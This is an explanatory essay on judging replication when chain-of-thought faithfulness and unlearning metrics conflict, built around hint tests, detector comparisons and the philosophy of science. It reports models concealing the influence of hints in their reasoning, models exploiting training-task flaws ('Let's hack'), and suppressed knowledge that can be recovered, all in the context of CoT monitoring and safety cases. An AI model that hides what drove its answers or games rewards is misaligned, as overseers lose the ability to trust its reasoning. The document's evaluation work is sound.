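# When faithfulness and unlearning metrics disagree: how to judge whether a result has replicated

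## Reasoning traces, unlearning and the scores used to judge them

Large language models are programs that produce text one token (roughly a word or part of a word) at a time, using numerical weights set by training on very large collections of text. Safety researchers often want to know whether the reasoning a model writes before an answer reflects how the answer came about, which they call faithfulness. They also want to know whether unlearning, a procedure meant to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model, has worked. The model's ordinary answers do not reveal either. Both fields use many different scores, which often give conflicting results for the same models. A follow-up study that fails to match an earlier one may therefore have found something new about language models, or it may only have used a different score.

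### Chains of thought

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, gives the example of a user who asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, applies Pythagoras' theorem to get 13 cm, adds the three lengths and answers 30 cm. An ordinary model will write out such reasoning when told to think step by step. Developers train reasoning models to do so at length, with rewards that depend mainly on whether the final answer is right.

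A model's chain of thought often improves its answers, but safety researchers care about it because they can read it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper with authors from several leading AI developers, describe an automated monitor that reads the chain of thought and flags signs of misbehaviour. The developer can then block the action, replace it or investigate it. Models that exploited flaws in their training tasks have written phrases like "Let's hack" in their chains of thought.

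Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to be useful. The first is that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which process each token through a fixed stack of layers. Information from the upper layers can get back to the lower ones only through tokens already in the text, so a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the text. The second is that a model may reason in writing even on easier tasks, where it doesn't need to, because training has given it that tendency. Later training could weaken it.

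Researchers well outside safety work rely on chains of thought. Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treat them as a way to interpret the model. These include papers on medical diagnosis, law and self-driving cars.

### What it means for a chain of thought to be faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to a person. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

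For example, suppose the triangle prompt also contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and the model answers 32. If its chain of thought goes through the same steps as before and never mentions the false line, a reader will attribute the mistake to bad arithmetic. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes both this failure by omission and a second kind of failure, in which the text contains reasoning that was not the model's real reasoning.

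Barez and colleagues also require the steps to be sound, so a chain of thought that accurately recorded a mistake would be faithful by Jacovi and Goldberg's definition but not by theirs. The common tests do not check soundness, so the workable definition is the narrower one, in which faithfulness is the degree to which a chain of thought reflects what actually produced the answer. Faithfulness has to be a matter of degree because no explanation would meet a yes-or-no standard. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find a case where it departs from the model's processing.

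Even under the narrow definition, faithfulness involves several properties, and a chain of thought can have one without another. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats a response as a path from prompt to chain of thought to answer, and counts it as unfaithful when information bypasses the chain of thought. The paper distinguishes sufficiency (the chain of thought determines the answer), completeness (it captures everything in the prompt that bears on the answer) and necessity (altering it changes the answer). A model might write a flawless derivation from which anyone could read the answer, yet give the same answer when the derivation is deleted. That chain of thought looks sufficient but is not necessary, so researchers who test different properties can reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

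### Unlearning, and two things it can mean

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge but keeps its other abilities. The demand comes partly from law, because Article 17 of the European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right to have personal data erased. Copyright holders also want models to stop reproducing their works, and safety researchers want models without detailed knowledge of weapons.

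The forget set is the material to be unlearned, and the retain set is the material whose knowledge should survive. Both can be difficult to choose. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) consider a song's owner who asks a developer to stop a model from reproducing the song. The owner cannot know which web pages, quotations and near-copies in a trillion-token corpus taught the model the lyrics, but somebody has to decide which of them go into the forget set. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) stress in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that the retain set also shapes the task, because the model may lose whatever knowledge the developer fails to protect.

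*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the standard goal of unlearning, which is a model that behaves like a reference model retrained without the forget set. In *SoK*, an overview of the field, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) write this as minimising the distance D(p, p\*), where p is the candidate model's output distribution and p\* is the retrained reference's. Retraining a large model for every request costs too much, so developers approximate the result. The best-known method, gradient ascent, increases the model's loss on the forget set, which makes the unwanted text less probable. Developers usually add a second term that penalises worse performance on the retain set.

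Such a procedure may suppress knowledge or remove it. Suppression leaves the knowledge in a language model's weights and stops the model from showing it, while removal means that the knowledge is no longer there. A receptionist whose manager forbids her to give out a doctor's home number still remembers it, as in suppression. Removal is more like her joining the clinic after the manager had shredded the only card with the number on it, so that no caller could coax it out of her. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) adds an intermediate level, at which a method weakens the model's internal representations without erasing them.

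Not every use of unlearning requires removing the knowledge from the model. Ren and colleagues think that data protection law may require removal but that suppression may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge. Shankar and colleagues argue that only true forgetting is a meaningful defence when the knowledge is hazardous. Much of this disagreement is about how much access outsiders have to the model. If they can only send prompts to a company's server, suppression at least stops casual users. But once they have the weights, they can train the model further and recover whatever knowledge remains.

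A model retrained without certain documents can still have the knowledge they contained. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that a developer could delete every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data, retrain from scratch, and still get a model that draws something very like Spiderman, because models generalise from the remaining data. A study of unlearning therefore has to specify whether it is about removing the influence of particular documents or removing the knowledge itself.

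### Constructs and measures

Psychologists study properties that can't be observed directly, such as personality, and their terms are useful here. A construct is the property a study is meant to assess, such as faithfulness or absence of knowledge. A measure, or metric, is the procedure that turns a model's behaviour into a score for that construct. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with GSM8K, a widely used mathematics test. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the measure is a set of grade-school word problems with a rule that counts an answer as correct only if it matches the key exactly. Construct validity is the degree to which the score supports claims about the construct.

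*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) observes that mathematical ability, unlike length, has no agreed metric, so researchers need to show that a benchmark measures it. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4 percent of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that a reliable benchmark is not the goal in itself, because a procedure can return the same number every time and still measure the wrong thing.

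As Jacovi and Goldberg explain, people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can supply correct labels to check a faithfulness test against. Human ratings of a chain of thought measure how plausible it is rather than how faithful it is.

Showing that a model lacks some knowledge is hard for a different reason, which is that it requires proving a negative. A model stores what it has learned across billions of entangled weights, so there is no single entry to check. A model that fails one question may still answer a paraphrase of it, which Peleg and colleagues call under-forgetting. Ren and colleagues conclude that no empirical method can conclusively verify removal. Every percentage reported in either field is therefore a proxy, a measurement of something observable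 that researchers assume varies with the property they want to measure.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, remark that researchers have measured faithfulness in several different ways. The main families are these:

- In a hint test, the researcher plants a cue in the prompt, picks out the cases where it swayed the answer, and uses an acknowledgement detector (a word-matching rule or a second model acting as judge) to see whether the chain of thought mentions it; *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and Chen and colleagues in 2025 for tests of this kind.
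- In a contextual test of reliance, the researcher cuts or corrupts the written reasoning and checks whether the answer changes, an approach for which the same paper cites Lanham and colleagues in 2023 and Paul and colleagues in 2024.
- In a parametric test, the researcher alters the model's weights instead of the text it reads.
- Gradient-based measures compare how strongly the answer depends on the tokens of the prompt and on those of the chain of thought.
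- Monitorability scores concern a neighbouring construct, whether an overseer could use the text, and *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) approaches it through two proxies, legibility and coverage.

For unlearning, researchers choose among another set:

- Answer-based scores record multiple-choice accuracy on the forgotten material, word overlap with the true answer, or the probability the model gives to that answer.
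- In a membership inference attack, the researcher tries to work out from a model's outputs whether a given text was in its training data.
- Adversarial prompting means searching for wordings that bring the knowledge back.
- Relearning tests measure recoverability, which is how easily the knowledge returns, for example after brief further training.
- Representation-level measures compare the model's internal activity before and after unlearning.
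- Utility scores track what the model can still do outside the forget set.

### One model, two numbers

Suppose a team adds the hint "a professor thinks the answer is C" to a model's questions, and the hint changes the answer in 200 cases. The team searches those 200 chains of thought for words such as "professor" or "hint", finds them in 80, and reports that the model acknowledges hints 40 percent of the time. Months later, another team tests what is nominally the same model with its own questions. It also collects 200 changed answers, but it uses a second language model to judge whether each chain of thought acknowledges the hint. By that measure 150 do, and the team reports 75 percent.

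The developer may have updated the model between the two studies. The later questions may have drawn out fuller reasoning, or the word list may have missed acknowledgements that were phrased differently. The judge may also have given credit for passing mentions of the professor, without any sign that the professor's opinion decided the answer. The two percentages are consistent with all of these explanations. The later study was a conceptual replication, which tests the same claim with a different measure. A direct replication would have kept the word list. Neither team kept its transcripts, so no one can score the same outputs both ways. In unlearning, the two numbers can differ without conflicting, because a model could answer 40 percent of questions about a forgotten book when first asked and 75 percent after a little further training.

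Such numbers can end up as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Some safety cases argue that the model is incapable of causing one. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, gives the example of a model that cannot build a bioweapon because it has no knowledge of bioweapons. Unlearning could support that claim if it removed the knowledge. If unlearning only suppressed the knowledge, the argument fails against anyone able to recover it. A low score on a multiple-choice test does not show whether the knowledge was removed or suppressed.

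Schulz also sketches an argument based on monitoring, that a model cannot do serious harm without its chain of thought and that a monitor would catch dangerous reasoning there. This argument can hold even if much of the chain of thought is unfaithful, for example because of irrelevant padding, but only if the dangerous steps appear in a form the monitor can read. A hint test on easy questions is only weak evidence of whether they do. Korbak and colleagues similarly object that existing faithfulness tests do not separate a model's need to reason in writing from its tendency to do so, and they warn against a false sense of safety. They still want developers to publish monitorability results once credible evaluations exist, and to consider them when deciding whether to deploy a model. If the developer in the invented case had set its threshold at 60 percent, it would hold the model back based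 on the first team's figure and release it based on the second's.

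## What it means to replicate a result when the measure can change

Replicating a study ordinarily means running it again with new data to see whether the finding recurs. Direct replication uses the original measure and conceptual replication uses a different one, but both need new data. In *What is replication?*, Nosek and Errington (2020) use "reproducibility" for repeating the same analysis on the old data and "robustness" for trying a different analysis on the old data. If the second team in the invented hint study had rescored the first team's 200 transcripts with its own judge model, it would have been testing robustness.

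Nosek and Errington note that even in a direct replication, the units, treatments, outcomes and settings inevitably differ in some respect from those of the original study. In a hint test, the units are the models and the questions, the treatment is the hint, and the outcome is what the acknowledgement detector returns. The settings include the prompt format and how randomly the model chooses words. A researcher who keeps the detector but writes new questions is assuming that the choice of questions doesn't matter, and may be wrong.

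### Three accounts of replication

Nosek and Errington think the ordinary definition puts too much weight on procedure. They define a replication as a study for which any outcome would be diagnostic evidence about a claim from earlier research. A result that agrees with the claim must raise confidence in it, and one that disagrees must lower it, though not necessarily by the same amount. They think many conceptual replications fail the second condition, because researchers count a positive result as support but treat a negative one, at most, as a sign that the claim doesn't hold everywhere. Nosek and Errington call such a study a generalizability test.

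Suppose the first team had claimed that models usually hide the influence of hints. On this account, the second team's study would be a replication only if a high acknowledgement rate would have reduced that team's confidence in the claim. Nosek and Errington accept that two readers could disagree about whether it was one. They worry more about people deciding what counts as a replication after seeing the outcome, because supporters of a claim can then dismiss every failure as "not really a replication". They advise young fields to stay close to the original methods, since nobody yet knows which changes matter. They regard a replication with a different method as a milestone of a field's maturity, and research on faithfulness or unlearning probably has not reached it.

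In *What Is a Replication?*, Machery (2020) draws on the statistical distinction between random and fixed factors. A factor in an experiment is random if the researcher treats the values used as a sample from a larger population, and fixed if only those values are of interest. Participants in a psychology experiment are normally a random factor. Machery defines a replication as an experiment that draws a new sample of whatever the original treated as random, to assess how reliable the original was. A study that uses a different detector is therefore a replication if the first team regarded its word list as one of many acceptable detectors and the new one is among them. If the team cared only about that word list, a study with a judge model extends the work to a new measure rather than replicating it. Machery concludes that the notion of conceptual replication is confused and that the dispute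 over whether direct or conceptual replication is better should be dropped.

This is hard to apply to language models because papers seldom say which population of detectors theirs came from. Philosophers have also raised more general objections. Fletcher, Jones and Rothman (2021), in *Discussion*, argue that Machery's account differs little in substance from existing accounts based on the function of replication, and that it is too restrictive about what researchers may generalise from a replication. Matarese, in *Against the Resampling Account of Replication*, defends the distinction between direct and conceptual replication and calls Machery's proposal a misleading "semantic shift".

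Feest (2019), in *Why Replication Is Overrated*, is sceptical of both kinds of replication. She argues that direct replication can at most rule out random error. It can't reveal systematic error, which arises when researchers attribute an effect to the wrong feature of an experiment. Conceptual replication has a different problem. Calling the second team's study a conceptual replication assumes that the word list and the judge model measure the same thing, and the conflicting percentages put that in doubt. Feest would call the study exploration, meaning work that helps researchers find out what effect they have. Irvine, in *The Role of Replication Studies in Theory Building*, similarly argues that good replications need a great deal of theory beforehand, and that even good conceptual ones add little to theory.

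So the same study could be called a conceptual replication, a generalizability test, an extension or an exploration. The label matters less than whether a conflicting result from a new measure counts against the original claim, and all three accounts agree that it doesn't automatically do so. Nosek and Errington think it counts if the claim predicted the opposite result. Machery thinks it counts if the original study was meant to cover measures of that sort. Feest thinks researchers often don't understand their concepts well enough to tell whether it counts.

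### Why a mismatch leaves the fault open

The reason for this caution can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. A score bears on a claim about a construct only together with the assumption that the measure tracks the construct.
2. If the score contradicts the claim, logic alone implies only that the claim or the assumption is false.
3. To check the assumption, researchers need some way of knowing what the correct score would be.
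4. For faithfulness and for the removal of knowledge, they usually have no way of knowing this apart from the measures in dispute.

A mismatch between studies with different measures does not by itself refute the earlier claim. The claim predicts a particular score only when combined with an assumption about the measure. If the score differs from the prediction, then the claim, the assumption or both are false. Real studies also assume that the code ran correctly and that the sample was large enough, so one of those assumptions may be false instead.

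The first two premises are a version of the Duhem-Quine thesis. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist working around 1900, argued that physicists can test hypotheses only in groups, and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the point to all knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes one of Duhem's examples, Foucault's experiment on the speed of light. The theory that light consists of particles implied that it would travel faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. Physicists took Foucault's result to show that light is faster in air. Duhem argued that the result showed only that the particle system of Newton and his successors was wrong somewhere, not which part was wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, Foucault saw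 a greenish spot of light to the right of a whitish one, and any conclusion about speed required further assumptions. Similarly, a researcher running a hint test observes some text, and the acknowledgement rate depends on a rule for reading it.

A critic of the first premise could say that researchers should claim less. They could report only that a word list matched 80 of 200 transcripts, which requires no assumption about faithfulness. Feest discusses this option and accepts that it is cautious, but it gives up any claim about what kind of effect the researchers have found. It would also be of no use in a safety case, where the argument is about whether a monitor can rely on the model's reasoning.

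The philosopher Larry Laudan attacked the second premise, or at least the sweeping conclusions people drew from it. He argued that even if logic permits a researcher to blame any assumption, some choices are more reasonable than others. Quine's defenders answer that our standards of reasonableness are themselves open to revision. That reply is hard to refute, but it gives little help to someone trying to explain why two percentages differ. The history of astronomy is more useful. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, Adams and Leverrier kept the theory and blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth should be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan. It didn't exist, and the anomaly remained until Einstein's general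 theory of relativity explained it. Blaming an auxiliary assumption was reasonable both times because it gave astronomers something to look for. Similarly, it is reasonable to suggest that a detector was faulty if you can say which transcripts it should have misread.

The third premise comes from the sociologist Harry Collins, who described a problem he called the experimenters' regress. Scientists judge a result correct if a properly working instrument gave it, but they judge whether the instrument works properly by whether it gives correct results. His main case was the search for gravity waves. The physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected them, but six other experiments found nothing. To know who had built a good detector, physicists needed to know whether detectable waves were reaching the Earth, which was what they had built the detectors to find out. Collins thought that negotiation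 within the scientific community ends such disputes, and that scientists' interests help decide the outcome.

Allan Franklin, a historian and philosopher of physics, thinks that the physicists had good reasons for rejecting Weber's results. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) recounts, Weber's critics exchanged data and analysis programs with each other. They ran Weber's preferred analysis on their own data and still found no signal. They also fed pulses of known energy into their detectors and picked them up, which Weber could not do with his. Weber admitted to a programming error that had produced spurious coincidences between his two detectors, and he had reported coincidences between recordings made four hours apart. (Physicists did detect gravitational waves in 2015, with far more sensitive instruments, but this did not vindicate Weber's readings.)

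Collins (1985) answers in *Changing Order* that calibration only shifts the dispute to whether the test signal resembles the real one. Weber could have denied that the artificial pulses resembled gravity waves and gone on defending his results for longer. Franklin responds, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, that the gravity-wave case is not at all typical of experiments in physics. In Collins's own account of scientists who struggled to copy a laser, nobody doubted when one was working.

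On the whole, Franklin has the stronger argument for physics. Whether his answer also applies to language models depends on the fourth premise. A test of faithfulness seems closer to Weber's detector than to a laser, because it produces nothing like a visible beam to show that it worked. The best objection to the fourth premise is that researchers can sometimes build reference models whose true state they know, such as a model that never saw the forget set, and use them to calibrate a metric. Collins's worry still applies in a milder form, because the reference model may not closely resemble the models that people want to test.

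### Four combinations of measure and result

What a follow-up study can show depends on whether it kept the measure and whether it got the same result.

If both the measure and the result are the same, chance and careless statistics become less likely explanations of the original finding. The finding may still be an artefact of the measuring procedure. Suppose the word list contains "professor" and "hint" but the models often write "the expert cited above". Both teams will undercount acknowledgements in the same way, and both may report 40 percent. More teams could get the same figure without anyone learning that it is too low. Feest makes this point about systematic error, and it applies especially when laboratories share code, because a bug in a shared scoring script will distort every team's results in the same way.

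When two studies use the same measure but get different results, the main remaining explanations are chance, a mistake in one of the studies, or a real difference between the conditions. Nosek and Errington describe how such a difference can go unnoticed for years. Otto Loewi showed that stimulating a frog's vagus nerve releases a chemical that slows the heart, but others failed to repeat the experiment, and so did Loewi. He had first used winter frogs, while the failed attempts used summer frogs, whose hearts respond differently to the chemical. The attempts had looked like replications until physiologists understood the role of the season. A commercial model could cause the same problem if its developer updates it between two studies, and the update may be harder to notice because the model's name may not change.

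Keeping the measure the same is also difficult. If the detector is a judge model on another company's servers, it may change too. Even a fixed word list can become less accurate when a new model phrases its reasoning differently. To rule out the measure as the cause of a different result, a team has to check its accuracy again on the new outputs.

A replication is most encouraging when a different measure gives the same result. The philosopher Ian Hacking gave the example of dense bodies in cells, which appear as the same pattern of dots under ordinary, fluorescence, electron and other microscopes. These instruments work on different physical principles and produce different errors, so it would be a preposterous coincidence if they all showed the same false pattern. The argument is weaker if the instruments share a source of error. Two judge models with similar training may both give credit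 for the same irrelevant remark, in which case their agreement is little more evidence than one model's score.

Matching totals are weaker evidence of replication than matching results on individual transcripts. If a word list and a judge each find acknowledgements in 80 of the same 200 transcripts, both give a rate of 40 percent, but they might have flagged the same 80 transcripts or two sets with none in common. If their choices were unrelated, about 32 transcripts (40 percent of 80) would be in both sets by chance. Telling these cases apart requires the transcripts, because the published percentages would be the same in each.

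A study supports the fewest conclusions when both its measure and its result differ from the original's. The original claim may be false, either measure may be bad, or the two may measure different properties and both results may be right. Feest's main example is the Mozart effect. Rauscher, Shaw and Ky reported in 1993 that listening to a Mozart sonata improved people's spatial reasoning, which they measured with part of the Stanford-Binet intelligence test. Later researchers used other measures and did not find the effect. Rauscher then conceded that it was confined to the kind of spatial reasoning that the Stanford-Binet measures. Another critic suggested that the music worked because it was upbeat and put people in a good mood, and that little of the effect was specific to Mozart.

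Scientists now largely regard the Mozart effect as debunked, but Feest argues that the dispute was mainly about how broad the effect was, and only secondarily about whether Rauscher had found one at all. The critics had exposed an unstated assumption that one subtest represented spatial reasoning in general. A researcher who reports a new faithfulness score and declares an old finding refuted may only have exposed a similar assumption, which is still worth doing. To show more than that, the researcher needs a bridging comparison, which applies both measures to the same outputs or models.

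### Convergent and discriminant validity

According to Feest, a strong correlation between the results of two measures suggests that they measure the same construct, though researchers can only find this out afterwards and can't assume it when designing the study. In psychology, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed a systematic version of this idea in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. Researchers measure at least two constructs with at least two methods each and compare all the correlations. Convergent validity means that different methods agree when they measure the same construct. Discriminant validity means that measures of different constructs do not agree too closely, even when they use the same method.

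Suppose a judge model and a simple text rule each score 500 chains of thought for two constructs, faithfulness and clarity of writing. The judge's faithfulness scores have a correlation of 0.3 with the text rule's faithfulness scores, but 0.8 with the judge's own clarity scores. The judge seems to be rewarding good prose when it scores faithfulness. A researcher who tested only whether the judge's scores were stable would have missed this, because a judge can reward good prose consistently.

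Two measures can be highly correlated and still give very different levels, because correlation depends on relative position. If a judge always credits more transcripts than a word list does, three models might score 20, 30 and 40 percent by the word list and 55, 65 and 75 percent by the judge. Both measures put the models in the same order, but a study that compared 40 percent from the word list with 75 percent from the judge would report a 35-point increase that came only from switching measures. Low correlation is also ambiguous. A test of sufficiency and a test of necessity may disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different properties that are both called "faithfulness".

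Research on language models often lacks checks of construct validity, as the review by Bean and colleagues showed. Without that evidence, a failed replication with a new measure is hard to interpret, because nobody established what the old measure measured.

### What counts as the same result

The four combinations above take for granted that everyone can tell when two results are the same. Nosek and Errington (2017), in *Making sense of replications*, raise this as a problem in its own right while discussing the first five replications from a large project in cancer biology, whose results were mixed. The clearest demonstration comes from psychology. The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science*, repeated 100 published studies and judged the outcomes in several ways:

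| Criterion of success | Share that met it |
|---|---|
| The replication found a statistically significant effect | 36% |
| The original effect size lay within the replication's 95 percent confidence interval | 47% |
| The replicating team judged that it had replicated the original result | 39% |
| The effect was significant when original and new data were combined | 68% |

Of the original studies, 97 percent had reported significant results. A result is statistically significant if it would be unlikely to arise by chance were there no real effect, and a confidence interval is a range of values compatible with the data, allowing for sampling error. The criteria test different things, so a small study can fail to reach significance even though its estimate is close to the original. Combining the data is more lenient, but it assumes that the original results were unbiased, which is doubtful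 if journals prefer to publish striking findings. Feest's summary that more than 60 percent of the studies failed to replicate fits the first and third criteria, but not the other two. Nosek and Errington report that 90 of 190 claims, or 47 percent, replicated across six replication efforts in the social and behavioural sciences, judged by each study's own primary criterion.

Whether the second of the invented hint studies replicates the first also depends on what counts as success. The first team found that models acknowledged the hint 40 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval roughly 33 to 47), and the second team found 75 percent (roughly 69 to 81). If success means a similar estimate, the replication failed badly. It also failed if the original claim was that models acknowledge hints less than half the time. But if the claim was that models sometimes leave out a hint that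 changed their answer, the second study supports it, because the judge found no acknowledgement in a quarter of the transcripts.

Researchers therefore need to state the claim and the criterion before they see the new scores, and to report the uncertainty in those scores. Bean and colleagues found that only 16 percent of the benchmark studies they reviewed used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Without these, a reader can't rule out that results differ by chance, even when two studies use the same measure.

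## Acknowledging a hint: one definition of faithfulness, several detectors

According to *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025), most published claims that chains of thought are unfaithful rest on hint tests. When a hint changes a model's answer, the researcher knows part of what caused it, which is rarely true of ordinary reasoning. But the measured rate at which chains of thought acknowledge the hint still depends on how the researcher runs each step of the test and which detector they use.

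### Where the test came from

Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added biasing features to prompts from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks on which language models had performed poorly. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), these features included worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern, and answers attributed to an authority figure. The features shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought rarely mentioned the features.

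In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They planted six types of hint in multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam covering 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to the summary *Reasoning for No Reason*, when the models appeared to rely on a hint, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Chen and colleagues also found, according to Young, that unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, and that further training that rewarded correct outcomes raised faithfulness only modestly before the gains levelled off.

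Later accounts differ on what the 39 percent covers. *Lie to Me* and *Reasoning for No Reason* both present it as the rate for hints in general. But the introduction to *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applies it only to sycophantic hints, which tempt the model to agree with somebody's stated opinion. The general reading is much more likely, since the paper's abstract drops the restriction. The difference matters when comparing the figure with a later one, because DeepSeek-R1 acknowledges some types of hint far more often than others.

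### The four steps

Young followed Chen and colleagues' design with 12 open-weight reasoning models (models whose developers publish the weights) and 498 questions, 300 from MMLU and 198 from GPQA. The test has four steps:

1. The researcher asks a question without a hint and records the model's answer.
2. The researcher asks it again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. The researcher keeps the case only if the model's new answer differs from the old one and matches the hint.
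4. An acknowledgement detector sorts the remaining chains of thought, and the acknowledgement rate is the share that acknowledge the hint.

The baseline answer matters because models sometimes change their answers by chance. Suppose hints appear to sway 200 answers and the detector finds 80 acknowledgements, a rate of 40 percent. If 20 of those answers would have moved to the hinted option anyway, and none of the 20 chains of thought mentions the hint, the rate among answers that the hint changed is 80 out of 180, or 44 percent. Young reduced this problem by running the models at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next token, though he warns that hosted models may not give the same output twice. Chen and colleagues adjust their scores for chance switches, whereas Young's formula divides acknowledgements by all switches.

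The choice of hint has a much larger effect. In Young's data, a Claude judge found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 31.0 percent of hints claiming that it had given a certain answer before, 62.1 percent of hints citing a professor's opinion, and 87.8 percent of hints offering an answer supposedly taken from a database without authorisation. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, compared types of model as well as types of hint. When the hint was that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, DeepSeek's reasoning model mentioned it 59 percent of the time, and the best model without reasoning training did so 13 percent of the time. When the hint was a pattern of black squares marking the correct options in earlier examples, the best model without reasoning training mentioned it 3 percent of the time.

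How often a model acknowledges a hint may also depend on whether the hint is helpful. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, given 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. All of Young's own hints point to wrong answers, so his rates may be weak evidence of how models treat helpful hints.

The third step discards every case where the hint failed, so a model's acknowledgement rate depends on how easily hints sway it. Averaged across hint types, hints moved MiniMax-M2.5 to the suggested answer in 20.2 percent of runs and Qwen3.5-27B in 44.6 percent. Each model's rate therefore comes from a different set of questions. The mix of hints also changes, because the more persuasive types supply more cases. The claims about unauthorised access and about what the grading system expected account for 59 percent of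 Young's cases, and models acknowledge both fairly often. With the same labels, DeepSeek-R1's rate is 74.8 percent if every case counts equally and 66.6 percent if its rates for the five hint types are averaged.

Some researchers may not discard these cases. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) reports acknowledgement rates for Gemini-2-Flash, a Google model, from 2.25 to 88.54 percent, depending on the dataset and the form of the hint. Those percentages correspond to 2 of 89 and 85 of 96 responses, and 89 and 96 are the numbers of validly formatted responses if each condition had 100 questions. The rates therefore seem to cover every valid response, including any where the model would have given the same answer without the hint. In the condition with the 2.25 percent rate, the hint was the correct answer and the model was right every time, so some responses that don't mention the hint may be honest because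 the model didn't use it.

The researcher also has to choose which text to search for acknowledgements. Reasoning models write a reasoning trace and then a separate answer for the user. Using a simple keyword list, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the traces but only about 28.6 percent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0 and 0.0 percent. He suggests that models recognise the hint's influence internally and suppress any mention of it in what they show the user. A simpler explanation is that his instructions asked for the final answer as a single letter, which left a model that complied no room to acknowledge the hint there.

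### Three detectors on the same transcripts

The fourth step is the one that Young isolates in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*. He took the 10,276 cases in which a text hint had swayed one of the 12 models and scored all of them with three detectors:

- A pattern matcher searches for phrases typical of each hint, such as "professor" followed by "said" or "believes", and found acknowledgements in 74.4 percent of cases.
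- A pipeline applies the same patterns and then passes every transcript without a match to three language models, which vote on it; its rate was 82.6 percent.
- Claude Sonnet 4, acting as a single judge, read all the transcripts and found acknowledgements in 69.7 percent.

The models and hints were the same throughout, so the detectors must account for the differences. The two teams in the invented hint study could not make this kind of bridging comparison. Running the Claude judge on the whole dataset cost only $48.99. The pipeline had to score at least as high as the pattern matcher, because its judges can add acknowledgements but not remove them. The design did not determine whether the Claude judge would score higher or lower than the other two.

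The overall gap of 12.9 percentage points between the pipeline and the Claude judge is an average of very different gaps:

| Hint | Transcripts | Pipeline | Claude judge | Acknowledged by pipeline only | Acknowledged by judge only | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion (sycophancy) | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 | 0.06 |
| The model's supposed earlier answer (consistency) | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 267 | 52 | 0.11 |
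| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 | 0.36 |
| An answer obtained by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 432 | 141 | 0.35 |
| The answer the grading system expects | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 | 0.42 |

The detectors' rates differ by 43.4 points on the professor's opinion hints but by only 2.9 points on the grading system hints. A study that used only grading hints could report nearly the same rate with either detector, but the choice would still matter because the detectors classified 543 of the 2,829 grading transcripts (19 percent) differently. The overall rates are close because most of these disagreements cancel out. The choice of detector also changes which models look most faithful.

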